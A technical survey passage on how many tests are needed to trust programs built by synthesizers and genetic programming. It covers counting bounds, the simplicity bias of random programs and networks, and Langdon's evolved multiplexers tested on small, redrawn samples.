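Most synthesizers, systems that build programs from examples, stop at the first program that fits, however few examples they were given. *SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the bound to determine when to stop. It needs a synthesizer that can count how many of its possible programs still fit the examples.

One of their tasks was to find the first four words in a string and put commas between them. After two examples, the synthesizer's program simply took the first two characters as the first word, because that happened to work both times. About 10^42 programs fitted the first example. Applying the bound at that point, with a 5% limit on the error rate and a 2% risk, would have called for 2,018 more examples. But the number of fitting programs fell quickly:

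| Examples seen | Programs that still fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^42 |
| 2 | about 10^20 |
| 3 | about 10^12 |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 7 | 216 |
| 12 | 18 |

SynGuar stopped counting after 12 examples and applied the bound to the 18 remaining programs. The bound required (ln 18 + ln 50)/0.05, or 137, more examples, for a total of 149. The first 12 examples do not count towards the 137 because they determined which programs were left. The 18 programs were fixed before SynGuar drew the other 137 examples, just as a finished program is fixed before its held-out tests. If only one program had been left, 79 more examples would have been enough.

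Wang and colleagues tested SynGuar on 16 text-processing tasks, with 32 runs each. It used 197 examples on average and returned a program equivalent to the target in 94% of runs, compared with 34% for the same synthesizer given four random examples. With a second synthesizer and 59 other tasks, it used 357 examples on average and returned an equivalent program in 90% of runs, compared with 68%. Equivalence is a stricter standard than the 5% limit, so a run that returned a non-equivalent program did not necessarily break the guarantee.

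The second synthesizer tried programs without conditions first, then programs with one condition and finally programs with two. On one task, 213 examples were enough to accept a program without conditions. Accepting a program from the larger sets would have taken about 1,300 or 2,400 examples. Trying the smallest set first saves examples when a simple program works.

Ten examples is more than many such systems use, but it is still few. In *CodeARC* (2025), OpenAI's language model o3-mini wrote functions from ten examples each. Of its first attempts, 67.6% passed all ten examples, but only 38.9% passed a more thorough check.

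GP systems cannot easily copy SynGuar's first phase, because they sample programs and do not count how many fit the examples. But they can draw fresh tests for the single program that a run returns, which is ordinary held-out testing.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, avoid counting in a different way. They assign each program f a probability p(f) in advance and replace ln|H| with ln(1/p(f)). The proof is the same except that each program receives a share of the risk d in proportion to its probability. The limit on the error rate after k tests becomes

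(ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/d)) / k.

If all programs in H are equally likely, p(f) is 1/|H| and the bound is the same as before. A language model can give recognisable code a much higher probability than that. If it gave a solution to Replace Space with Newline a probability of one in a million, the upper bound on the error rate after 100 tests would be 17% instead of 47%. If it gave the program a probability below 135^−9, the bound would be above 47%.

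Chan and Cotterell also reduce the number of correct answers a user must supply. Their system draws a set of inputs and runs candidate programs on all of them, which requires no correct answers. It groups the programs that agree on every input, then asks the user about the input whose answer should best distinguish the groups. It stops when one group holds more than half of the remaining probability. On 1,114 Python functions from the CodeARC benchmark, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model that chose its own questions, and used up to 10.5 fewer examples.

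However, the system can stop before it has the correct answer for every input in its set, and the limit on the error rate holds only if it has settled on the group that contains the target. It settles on a wrong group whenever that group started with a higher probability than the correct one and agrees with every answer given. Chan and Cotterell found that this was common because the language models were overconfident. The group the models rated most likely contained the target far less often than its probability implied. The best accuracy in their main comparison was 41.5%. The evidence from passing random tests that the user has fully answered does not depend on the language model in this way.

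### How many tests it takes to cover the code

Software testers face a related question, which is when further random tests will stop reaching new parts of a program. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, answered it with the bound of 1987. For each statement in the code, they distinguish three possibilities: every test runs it, no test runs it, or some do. With n statements there are 3^n combinations, and these take the place of the programs in H:

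k ≥ (n × ln 3 + ln(1/d)) / e.

Their example is a triangle classifier with 16 blocks of code. With e and d both at 10%, the formula gives 199 tests. In their run, test 112 was the first to reach the line for equilateral triangles. At these settings, each additional statement adds about 11 tests, so a program with a million statements would need about 11 million tests.

To check the formula, Walkinshaw and colleagues generated random tests for 7,198 Java classes and compared the share of statements reached by the number of tests it gave with the share reached by twice as many. After excluding the 4.7% of cases that crashed or ran out of time or memory, they found that doubling the tests changed this share by no more than ten percentage points in 99.7% of classes. The 22 exceptions tended to be larger classes, which the researchers suspect contain a lot of code that runs only under very rare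 conditions.

A test can execute a statement without revealing that it is wrong. The program from the previous section that returns x instead of the larger of x and y has only one statement, so any test covers it completely, even one where x is the right answer. Coverage does not reveal the missing comparison with y, because there is no code for it. Walkinshaw and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is an imperfect measure of tested behaviour, since it ignores the values of variables and how often a loop runs. Their formula guarantees only that more tests of the same kind will add little coverage, which may still be low. In some files of a driving simulator, a test set of the size they had calculated reached just 9% of the statements, and a larger set of 2,400 tests reached the same 9%.

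Like the other bounds, theirs requires a fixed input distribution. It therefore does not apply to methods that choose each test based on earlier results, such as Błądek and colleagues' use of a solver to find inputs on which a program fails.

### What a simple GP system learns from incomplete tests

The bounds so far do not depend on how the search works. *On the Time and Space Complexity of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2018) analyses the search in a very simple GP system. The system keeps one program, randomly inserts, deletes or replaces input bits in it, and accepts the new version if it does at least as well on the training tests. The target is the AND of n input bits, which is 1 only when all of them are 1. The programs can use only AND and the n bits, so a correct program must include every bit.

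Lissovoi and Oliveto proved that the system quickly fits a random training set but usually stops long before it has included all the bits. A program that contains v of the n bits is wrong only when those v bits are all 1 and some other bit is 0, which happens on about one input in 2^v. With 100 input bits, a program that uses ten of them has an error rate of about 0.1% and passes 1,000 random tests about 38% of the time. It generalises well by the usual measure, even though it ignores the other 90 bits. They also considered drawing new training tests at every step, and the system still reaches a low error rate if each step uses enough tests.

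The error rates are low because the target is 0 on all but one of its 2^n inputs, so a program that always outputs 0 would almost always pass too. When Lissovoi and Oliveto also allowed negated bits, the system could build such a program by combining a bit with its own negation. Even when the training set contained every possible input, the system was overwhelmingly unlikely to find the exact solution in any reasonable time, because a program that always outputs 0 fails only one test and is hard to improve. Lissovoi and Oliveto point out that in many real uses of such a circuit, the input with all bits at 1 would come up far more often than any other. If it made up a tenth of all inputs, a program that always outputs 0 would have an error rate of 10%.

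A few well-chosen tests do much better than random ones. Lissovoi and Oliveto proved that n training tests are enough for the system to find the exact function when there are no negated bits. Each test sets one bit to 0 and all the others to 1, so a program that leaves out that bit outputs 1 and fails. With negated bits, a program that always outputs 0 would pass all of these tests, so they added n + 1 copies of the test with every bit at 1. Failing that input then adds more to the error than failing all the other tests together. For 20 input bits, a set of 1,000 random tests has only about a 2% chance of containing even one of the n tests with a single 0.

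## What randomly generated programs compute

A guarantee that counts every possible program gives a lookup program the same weight as a correct one, however rarely a search would produce either. To find out which programs turn up often, researchers have run every program in a small language, or a large random sample from a bigger one, and recorded the function each computes. Their counts describe the simplest possible search, which generates programs at random and keeps any that pass the tests. Evolution also starts from random programs, so the counts serve as its baseline too.

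### Every program with up to three gates

The simplest programs on two input bits, x and y, use a single operation, or gate: AND, OR, NAND (the opposite of AND) or NOR (the opposite of OR). Each of the gate's two inputs can be x or y, so there are 16 such programs. There are also 16 functions of two bits, but the programs compute only eight of them: x, y, NOT x, NOT y and the four gates. Exactly two programs compute each of these eight functions. For example, AND(x, y) and AND(y, x) are the same function, and AND(x, x) and OR(x, x) both return x.

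Suppose the target is AND, and the training tests are the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), both with correct output 0. Four functions pass: AND, NOR, "always 0", and the function that outputs 1 when the two bits are equal. If we pick one of these four functions at random, it is AND with probability 1/4. But only AND and NOR have one-gate programs, so a random one-gate program that passes is AND with probability 1/2.

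If the target is instead XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, the correct output on both tests is 1. The programs that pass compute OR or NAND, so none of them is correct.

If a gate can also take its input from another gate, there are 256 programs with two gates and 5,120 with three. Running them all on the same two test inputs gives:

| | Random function | 1 gate | 2 gates | 3 gates |
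|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different functions computed | 16 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| Share with constant output | 12.5% | 0 | 25% | 31% |
| Chance that a passer is correct, target "always 0" | 25% | 0 | 50% | 58% |
| Same, target AND | 25% | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Same, target XOR | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1.2% |

For programs with two or three gates, this language's bias helps when the target is a constant and hurts badly when it is XOR. One-gate programs have an advantage when the target is AND, but longer programs do not.

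Constants are common because one gate can cancel everything below it, as in AND(x, NOR(x, y)), which is always 0. XOR is rare because most programs feed an input bit directly into the top gate. AND(x, …) is 0 whenever x is 0, whatever the rest of the program computes, but neither input bit of XOR determines the output alone. In a program for XOR, both inputs to the top gate must therefore come from other gates. Only 1,024 of the three-gate programs have that shape, and 16 of those compute XOR.

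Programs can be more likely to be completely correct without being more accurate on average. When the target is AND, the one-gate programs that pass the tests compute either AND, which is right on both untested inputs, or NOR, which is wrong on both. Their average accuracy on those inputs is 50%, the same as for random functions.

### Boolean functions of three and six inputs

Langdon and Poli made the same kind of count for three input bits and the same four gates. They counted both gates and input bits toward a program's size, ran every program up to size 13, and sampled 10 million random programs at each larger size they examined. Many of the 256 functions differ only in the order of their inputs, so Langdon and Poli sorted the functions into 80 groups.

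A program must reach some minimum size to compute a given function, and harder functions need larger programs. Above that size, the share of programs that compute the function rises quickly and then settles at a value that hardly changes as programs get longer. The easiest functions are common among the shortest programs, and their share falls to a stable value as length increases. Langdon and Poli found the same pattern in the scores of six-input programs.

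The available gates strongly affect where the shares settle. When Langdon and Poli added XOR as a fifth gate, the two three-bit parity functions became much more common and the shares of the 80 groups moved closer together. On six-bit even parity, the best program in any of their samples of 10 million without XOR scored 37 out of 64. With XOR, perfect programs were common enough to measure. In the two-input example, including XOR among the one-gate programs raises the chance that a program that passes the tests is correct from 0 to 1/3 when the target is XOR, and lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3 when the target is AND.

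Random programs also tend to ignore some of their inputs. A six-input program that ignores one input must output 1 on an even number of the 64 input combinations, and one that ignores two must output 1 on a multiple of four, so only a program that uses all six inputs can output 1 on an odd number. Half of all six-input functions output 1 on an odd number of combinations, but only about a tenth of Langdon and Poli's random programs did.

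A program's shape matters as well as its size. In a "full" program, every branch runs to the same depth, so no input bit feeds directly into the top gate. Langdon and Poli found three-bit parity far more often among full programs than among programs in general, as the XOR count above would suggest. Constants were also more common, at 35% of full six-input programs compared with 18.6% overall. Koza's usual method of creating a GP system's first generation makes half the programs full, so even the starting population is not a uniform sample.

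Once random programs are well above the minimum size, P(correct) and P(pass) have both settled, so extra length should not change P(correct) / P(pass), the chance that a random program that passes the tests is correct. Longer programs leave room for more lookup programs, but the number of correct programs grows just as fast. The bound based on |H| gets worse with every added instruction because it counts only the programs that could be wrong and leaves out the growing number that are right.

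Langdon and Poli checked this on 261 problems: the 256 three-input functions, four six-input functions, and one problem in which a program steers an artificial ant along a trail of food. They expected it to hold in many other cases but noted that 261 examples do not prove a general rule.

### What happens in the limit

Langdon later proved that the shares approach a limit for programs that are simple lists of instructions. His smallest example is a computer with one bit of memory, which holds the input at the start and the output at the end. It has four instructions: set the bit to 0, set it to 1, flip it, or do nothing. Setting the bit to 0 or 1 permanently erases the input. Half the instructions do this, so a random program of ten instructions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of depending on its input. In the limit, half of all programs always output 0 and the other half always 1.

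Larger computers behave similarly if programs can overwrite their inputs. In *How many Good Programs are there?* (2003), Langdon found that most functions computed by random programs are constants and most of the rest are simple. The program length at which constants become the majority varies a great deal. For a randomly designed computer with N bits of memory and n input bits, *The distribution of amorphous computer outputs* gives a length of about 1.6 × n × 2^N instructions for 90% of programs to be constant. With eight bits of memory and three input bits, that is roughly 1,200 instructions.

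Random programs in such a language rarely pass varied tests. Langdon noted that protecting the inputs from being overwritten solves the problem, because a program can then read them again at any point. The tree-shaped programs in the earlier examples have this protection, so the share of them that compute constants levels off well below 100%.

Reversible circuits are at the opposite extreme. Their gates lose no information, so a circuit's final state determines its initial one. Langdon (2003), in *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal*, used a gate that flips one line when two other lines are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original state. A long random sequence of these gates acts like a thorough shuffle of cards, making every reversible mapping they can produce equally likely. If the circuit has at least one spare line, all 2^64 functions of six bits are also equally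 likely, so the chance that a random circuit computes the multiplexer is 2^−64.

Long random circuits of this kind are therefore equally likely to compute any function, as the no-free-lunch theorem assumes. Passing one test gives no information about whether a circuit will pass the next. As Langdon put it, "randomly passing the test cases gives no confidence that the program will generalise."

Short reversible circuits compute the multiplexer far more often than very long ones. Langdon sampled at least 100 million random circuits of each length, with no spare lines. About three in 100 million five-gate circuits computed the multiplexer. The rate rose to about ten in 100 million at ten gates, then fell towards the limit for long circuits, which is some two trillion times lower. The share of circuits that compute a function can therefore vary enormously with length before it stabilises, and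 it can take long circuits to reach that point.

### Counting programs and Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Woodward, Evans and Dempster, in *A Syntactic Justification for Occam's razor*, use Langdon's counts to defend it. If all programs are equally likely, the most likely function among those that fit the data is the one that the most programs compute. They assume that more programs compute one function than another exactly when the first is simpler, meaning that its shortest program is shorter. Under that assumption, the simplest function that fits the data is also the most likely to be right.

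Woodward and colleagues say they have not proved this assumption, and it fails in the three-gate example. The program x is a single symbol, while the shortest program for "always 0" needs two gates. Yet 784 of the three-gate programs always output 0, and only 368 return x. In long reversible circuits, simple functions have no advantage.

Even where simple functions do have more programs, how often a language produces each function depends on the language, and the problems people want to solve need not follow the same proportions. Woodward and colleagues offer a reason why they might. Some of the extra programs exist because the order of a gate's inputs often makes no difference, and Woodward and colleagues point to similar symmetries in physical laws. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not establish that the proportions match.

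The 1987 bound supports a preference for short programs for a different reason. There are few short programs, so it is unlikely that any wrong one passes by luck. The bound does not imply that short programs are more probable. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* points out that the same reasoning works equally well for a small set of very long programs. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, therefore defend methods based on such bounds as a practical foundation for learning algorithms, not as a proof of Occam's razor.

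*Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (2021) proves that, for one family of program-synthesis problems, a synthesizer that returns the smallest program consistent with its examples meets the conditions for a generalisation guarantee, while one that returns a random consistent program does not.

Langdon objects to the emphasis on minimal programs for another reason. There may be only one smallest correct program, but there are exponentially many larger ones, and a search may find those more easily. He evolved reversible circuits for the multiplexer with a population of 500. Four of ten runs succeeded when he allowed only five gates, the minimum, and all ten succeeded when he allowed 20 gates and six spare lines. He scored the circuits on all 64 inputs, so the experiment did not test whether they could generalise from a sample. He noted, however, that GP had already evolved general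 solutions from limited tests, and suggested that it must have a useful bias for the problems people give it.

### Simplicity bias

Counts like these are part of a wider pattern known as simplicity bias. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (2018), Dingle, Camargo and Louis studied systems that turn a random input into an output. Frequent outputs tend to be simple, and complex ones are rare.

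Ray Solomonoff began the theory of algorithmic probability, and Leonid Levin later made it precise. It describes what a universal computer, one that can run any program, outputs when fed random bits. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L, so an output that has a short program appears often. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Levin proved in 1974 that the probability of x is 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor. An output whose shortest program is ten bits longer is therefore about a thousand times rarer.

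No procedure can compute K(x) for every x, and most real systems are not universal computers. The corresponding rule for ordinary systems uses an estimate of complexity, K̃(x), and gives only an upper limit:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(x) − b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the system but not on x.

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, studied three systems small enough to examine closely. The first folds 15-letter RNA sequences into shapes. The second is a simple machine that reads a 30-bit string and writes a new string, and they ran it on all 2^30 possible inputs. The third is a single artificial neuron with seven inputs and coarse weights. In all three, complex outputs had low probability.

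The rule sets only an upper limit on how common an output is, so a simple output can still be rare. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) is about such outputs. Among the Boolean programs, the even-parity function is an example. It has a short description, but random programs made from AND, OR, NAND and NOR almost never compute it for six bits. Knowing only that a target is simple is therefore not enough to tell whether this bias would help.

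*Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) lists some conditions under which researchers expect simplicity bias. There should be many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. The rule connecting them should also be simple, because a complicated rule could assign high probability to any outputs. *Low complexity, low probability patterns* adds that the outputs must differ widely in probability. Long reversible circuits fail this last condition, since each of their possible mappings is equally likely.

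Nobody yet has a complete account of which systems show the bias. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) also notes that many known cases may have explanations specific to the system. For example, programs on Langdon's one-bit computer become constant because two of its four instructions erase the input, an explanation that doesn't depend on algorithmic probability.

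### Neural networks drawn at random

The most direct way to learn whether randomly drawn candidates that fit the training data also generalise is to draw many, keep those that fit, and run them on held-out data. Chiang and colleagues did this with neural networks in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which developers normally adjust in many small steps to reduce the error on the training data, a procedure called gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues instead guessed weights at random until a network fitted the training data. The networks they kept also did well on the held-out data.

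*Neural Redshift* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that the effect remained with a different formula for measuring training error, but disappeared with a network design that had no built-in preference for simple functions. Some weights make an ordinary network fit the training data and fail elsewhere, but random guessing seldom finds them because nearly all random weights give simple functions. The title of the 2023 paper credits the "loss landscape", the way training error varies with the weights, while *Neural Redshift* credits the way the network's design turns weights into functions.

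This agrees with the seven-bit experiment of Mingard and colleagues, in which trained networks did better than randomly picked functions on simple targets. Gradient descent might have caused some of the preference for simplicity in that experiment, but it can't have done so when the weights are guessed.

If each guess had a coin-flip chance of getting each example right, fitting 30 yes-or-no training examples would take about a billion guesses. A bias towards functions like the target reduces this number, but experiments that rely on guessing still have to use small training sets, or targets that random networks match easily.

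For larger networks there is a theorem. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network of width W and depth D, with weights picked uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. They assume that some much smaller network, of width w and depth d, computes the target almost exactly. The argument resembles the earlier bound in which each program starts with its own probability:

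1. The large network can contain the small one. This requires some of its weights to stay close to particular values, about wWD of them, while most of the others can be anything.
2. A randomly weighted large network therefore has at least a certain probability, p, of computing nearly the target function. This probability is tiny, but its logarithm depends on wWD and not on the total number of weights, which is about W²D.
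3. A network with an error rate of e or more fits n independent examples with probability at most exp(−en). Once n is large enough, this is much smaller than p, and almost all the networks that fit are good ones.

The resulting limit on the error rate is (ln(1/p) + ln(1/d′)) / n, where d′ is the accepted risk of being misled. If W is 1,000, D is 10 and w is 10, the large network has about nine million weights, but wWD is only 100,000.

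For a small network of depth 2, with ten inputs, all inputs and weights between −1 and 1, and answers accurate to 0.1, the theorem's formula multiplies the 100,000 by a factor of up to 49. At a factor of 49, bringing the limit below 100% would take nearly five million examples, times a further constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The theorem explains why randomly generated programs that pass the tests can generalise, but it is far too loose to predict how often they do.

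Madhow and Wang also allow some of the training labels to be wrong. The network must then reproduce those mistakes too, but it can still be right elsewhere. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the limit is roughly W × ε, so with a width of 1,000 the limit is useless unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

These results do not carry straight over to evolved programs. Random networks generalise because of how their weights translate into functions, and programming languages differ widely in how their programs translate into functions. A long reversible circuit chosen at random from those that pass the tests has no better than an even chance on the next yes-or-no test, and a random program that passes the tests but is built from AND, OR, NAND and NOR will do badly on parity. The experiments with networks show that even a simple search can find programs that generalise, provided the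 language already makes functions like the target likely.

Two functions that are equally common among random programs can have very different shares among evolved ones, because evolution does not draw programs at random. In his analysis of GP populations, Langdon describes programs whose offspring mostly compute the same function as they do, even after crossover and mutation. If such a program also scores well, its descendants soon take over the population.

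## Evolving multiplexers from a small sample of tests

Some problems have too many possible inputs to use them all during the search, but few enough to test one finished program on every input and settle whether it generalises. Multiplexers with 20 or 37 input bits are examples. In *A Many Threaded CUDA Interpreter for Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2010) evolved programs for both from small samples of tests, then ran the successful ones on every possible input.

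### The 20-input and 37-input runs

The smaller problem has four address bits and 16 data bits, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. The larger one has five address bits and 32 data bits, which gives 2^37 = 137,438,953,472. Langdon used graphics cards, which made a population of 262,144 practical because they can run thousands of programs at once. The programs were trees made of input bits and the gates AND, OR, NAND and NOR.

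Without IF among the building blocks, a program has to construct it from the gates, for example as

IF(a, x, y) = OR(AND(a, x), NOR(a, NOT(y))),

where NOT(y) can be NAND(y, y). Changing the outer OR to NOR gives the negated version at no extra cost. Nesting these expressions produces a correct program of 107 symbols for 20 inputs and one of 219 symbols for 37 inputs. The size limits in the experiment were 511 and 1,023 symbols.

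To choose each parent, the system drew a new sample of tests, ran four programs on it and took the one with the most correct outputs. A sample had 2,048 tests for the 20-input problem and 8,192 for the 37-input problem. Half the children came from crossover and half from mutation. Whenever a program passed its whole sample, the graphics card ran it on all possible inputs, stopping at the first wrong answer. A run ended when a program passed this check, or after 5,000 generations.

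The 20-input run succeeded in generation 423 with a program of 507 symbols, almost five times as long as necessary. Two runs of the 37-input problem, on different graphics cards, succeeded around generations 1,325 and 2,866. Langdon extracted the solutions and confirmed them on an ordinary computer. No one had previously solved the 20-input problem with tree-shaped programs, or attempted the 37-input one.

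The evolved solutions had error rates of zero, which the bound that counts every possible program could not have predicted. About 2^2,114 programs fit within the size limit for the 20-input multiplexer and about 2^4,697 within the limit for the 37-input one. Even if all the tests in a sample had been independent, the bound would have limited the error rate of a passing program, at 95% confidence, only to 72% on the 20-input problem and 40% on the 37-input one.

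### How the samples were built

The tests in a sample were not independent. A processor can apply AND to 32 pairs of bits in one step, so Langdon packed 32 tests into each operation. Across those 32 tests, five of the inputs took all 32 combinations of 0 and 1, while every other input stayed fixed. According to Langdon's slides for *A Many Threaded CUDA Interpreter for genetic programming* (2010), the system used each random setting of the other inputs twice, once as drawn and once with every bit flipped. The 8,192 tests therefore needed only 128 random numbers.

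This packing guarantees that each combination of the five inputs appears exactly 256 times in a sample of 8,192. If these inputs are the address bits of the 37-input problem, each of the 32 data bits supplies the correct answer equally often.

The sample is much weaker at exposing errors that depend on the other 32 inputs. Suppose a program is wrong for 1% of the settings of these inputs, whatever the values of the five packed inputs. Its chance of passing 8,192 independent tests would be less than 1 in 10^35, but its chance of passing tests on 128 random settings and their opposites would be at least 7%.

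### How many tests a line of descent met

A program's score depends on a single sample, but its parent had to win a tournament on a different sample, as did that program's parent, and so on back to the first generation. Multiplying the sample size by the number of generations gives the approximate number of tests along one such line:

| | 20 inputs | 37 inputs, shorter run | 37 inputs, longer run |
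|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in one sample | 2,048 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Generations | 423 | 1,325 | 2,866 |
| Tests drawn along one line | 866,304 | 10.9 million | 23.5 million |
| As a share of all possible inputs | 83% | 0.008% | 0.017% |

The 20-input result is weaker evidence of generalisation than a sample of 2,048 tests suggests, because 866,304 random draws would include about 56% of the possible inputs, allowing for repeats. In the longer 37-input run, a line of descent was tested on at most one in 5,900 possible inputs, yet the final program was correct on all of them.

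The population as a whole was run on many more tests, and crossover can combine code from different lines. If each program entered one tournament per generation, the system drew 65,536 samples per generation. Over the longer run, that is about 1.5 trillion tests, 11 times the number of possible inputs. But a tournament only selects one of four programs as a parent, which gives at most two bits of information whether the sample has one test or 8,192. Very little information about individual tests could therefore reach the final program.

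### Why the search found correct programs

Redrawing the samples removes most of the reward for memorising answers. On the 20-input problem, two samples of 2,048 tests share four tests on average. On the 37-input problem, two samples of 8,192 share about 0.0005 tests on average, so a program that had memorised the answers to one sample would gain almost nothing from them on the next.

The size limit also made memorising difficult. There are 2^8,192 possible sets of answers to 8,192 yes-or-no tests, but only about 2^4,697 programs within the size limit for the 37-input problem, so almost none of those sets has a program that reproduces it. The 20-input problem has more programs (2^2,114) than sets of answers (2^2,048), so the count alone does not rule out memorising. Langdon did not compare these runs with runs that kept one fixed sample, so it is unclear how much redrawing the sample contributed.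 Langdon and Harman (2013), in *Using Genetic Programming to Model Software*, recall from earlier work that using a random subsample in each generation reduced the amount of testing and helped with generalisation.

With a small sample, the worse program sometimes wins by chance. Langdon at first had the system keep drawing tests until a statistical test showed that one of the four programs was better than the other three. As the population converged, telling the best two apart took more and more tests. He abandoned the method mainly because he realised the search did not need such certainty. Instead he started with a small fixed sample size and doubled it until a run succeeded, which is how he arrived at 2,048 and 8,192.

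Running all four programs on the same sample considerably reduces the noise in comparing them. Suppose one program is right on 90% of inputs, and another is right on those and a further 1%. If each ran on its own 2,048 independent tests, the better program would fail to score higher about one time in seven. On a shared sample it can never score lower, and it ties only if the sample contains none of the inputs on which the two differ, which happens about once in a billion samples.

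In *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*, Langdon (2022) says that scoring is meant to guide the search, not to measure how well a program works. Each score ultimately affects only whether the program has a child, which is a noisy yes-or-no decision. This helps explain how a search can progress with little testing, but not why the final program is correct on inputs it was never tested on.

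Part of the answer may be that the multiplexer rewards partial solutions. Suppose a 37-input program handles j of the 32 addresses correctly and is right half the time on the others. Its share of correct outputs is

(32 + j) / 64.

Each additional address that a program handles correctly raises its score by 1/64, or 128 tests in a sample of 8,192. The search can therefore keep code that handles some addresses while looking for code that handles others. A program that handles only 31 of the 32 addresses correctly is very unlikely to pass by luck, because about 256 tests in an independent random sample use the remaining address. The chance of guessing 256 answers correctly is 2^−256.

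For most of each run, the best score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of generations. Langdon compares this to collecting a set of coupons by drawing them at random, where the first few different coupons come quickly and the last few take longest. The resemblance suggests that the main parts of the solution were about equally hard to find, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the scores, not from tracing which pieces of code survived.

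*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) gives some reason for caution. In its experiments, GP ran on the 6-input multiplexer for up to 100,000 generations and appeared not to evolve building blocks. Those runs used all 64 possible inputs and produced programs with more than a hundred million symbols, so they do not rule out the reuse of partial solutions in the much smaller programs of 2010.

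The target is also very regular. The same rule applies at every address, so 107 symbols are enough to give the right answer on more than a million inputs. But a short description does not guarantee that a search will succeed. Parity also has a short description, yet a program that ignores even one input bit is right on exactly half of all inputs, however well it handles the rest, so its score does not reflect how close it is to complete. The multiplexer is a more favourable target because small improvements to a program usually raise its score.

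### Near misses and the complete check

The search continued until a program passed the complete check. If a program passed its sample but failed on some other input, the run went on, and Langdon does not report how often this happened. The successes therefore show that evolution can find a fully correct program using small samples, but not how likely the first program to pass a sample is to be correct.

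Some wrong programs would pass easily. For example, using OR to combine a correct 37-input program with the AND of 16 data bits adds only 32 symbols but introduces errors. The added code outputs 1 only when all 16 of those bits are 1, which happens on one input in 65,536. This causes an error only when the correct output is 0, so the new program is wrong on one input in 262,144, or 524,288 of the possible inputs. It would still pass 8,192 independent tests about 97% of the time.

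In most programming problems nobody can test every possible input, and a developer who stopped at the first program to pass the sample of tests might end up with one like this.

### One changing test

The conference poster *Generalisation in genetic programming* (2011) goes further than the 2010 experiment and suggests that "just one test may be enough." That one test changes, as described in *Minimising Testing in Genetic Programming*, the longer report on the same work.

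A simple calculation shows how a search could still make progress. Suppose two programs are right on shares p and q of all inputs. The system runs both on one random test, picks the one that passes and chooses at random if they tie. It then picks the first program with probability

1/2 + (p − q)/2.

This holds even if the two programs tend to fail on the same inputs. A program that handles one more address than its rival on the 37-input multiplexer has an advantage of 1/64, so it wins 50.8% of the time. This preference is very weak, but it applies in every tournament, and a large population has many thousands of them in each generation. With a fixed test, selection would not favour further improvement in programs that passed it.

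Passing the current test is almost no evidence that a program is correct, so this kind of search can work only if something else, such as a complete check or a large held-out set, determines when it has succeeded.

### The 11-input multiplexer

Ferreira (2001), in *Gene Expression Programming*, had already evolved 11-input multiplexers from changing samples of tests. Gene expression programming is a variant of GP that stores each program as a fixed-length string and translates it into a tree before running it. With a population of 250 and a limit of 400 generations, 57 of 100 runs succeeded.

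Each generation used 160 of the 2,048 possible inputs, 20 for each of the eight addresses. A program scored one point for every correct output, plus a bonus of 180 for each address on which it passed all 20 tests. Passing all 20 tests for an address therefore earned 200 points, while passing 19 earned 19. The bonus was meant to encourage programs to handle one address after another, and the best programs came to do so.

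Ferreira also fixed most of the program's structure in advance. Every program was a tree of 13 IFs with 27 places for input bits, and evolution only chose which bit went in each place. That leaves 11^27 (about 10^28) possible programs, compared with about 10^616 functions of 11 bits. Since a multiplexer is naturally a tree of IFs, the system began with much of what a solution needs.

These runs also provide much less evidence about unseen inputs than the sample size suggests. After 13 generations, a run had drawn more tests than there are possible inputs. One correct program appeared in generation 390, after the system had drawn 62,400 tests, about 30 times the number of possible inputs.

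In another of Ferreira's experiments, programs had to stack letters in the right order to spell a word. Each generation of programs was tested on nine new random arrangements of the letters and one empty stack. Once a program reached the maximum score, the best score in the population stayed there as the arrangements changed, which Ferreira took as evidence that the programs worked in general. If one unchanged program keeps passing new random tests, those tests serve as held-out tests for it. The best score alone is weaker evidence, because it can belong to different programs in different generations.

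### Multiplication circuits with evolving tests

The tests can also evolve. In *Evolving inductive generalization via genetic selfassembly*, Füchslin, Maeke and colleagues (2007) evolved circuits that multiply binary numbers, using a population of 32. Each individual carried the designs of about six types of logic block, along with 16 multiplication problems. When two individuals competed, the system scored each one's circuit on the other's problems. An individual with harder problems was more likely to win, so the problems tended to become harder as the circuits improved.

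The system builds a circuit by placing copies of the blocks next to each other wherever their edges match, until they fill a board. The same few designs produce a circuit for larger numbers when the board is larger. The score first counts how many output bits, starting from the lowest, are right on all 16 problems, then gives partial credit for the next few. A circuit can therefore raise its score by getting the low bits right before it can get the whole product right.

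Füchslin and colleagues distinguish structural improvements from lucky fits to particular problems. In binary, multiplying by a power of two shifts the digits, so a circuit that evolves to shift them gets a whole class of problems right. A circuit might also produce the correct answer to 37 × 16 by chance, without getting any better at other multiplications.

In successful runs, output bits six to eight took the longest to get right. The higher bits then needed no further search, because the circuit already contained a general method. The researchers checked the circuits they presented on every pair of numbers of the stated size, and analysed the logic of the blocks to show that the same designs would work for numbers of any length. Earlier unconstrained searches had managed at most 4-bit numbers, with circuits that did not extend to larger ones.

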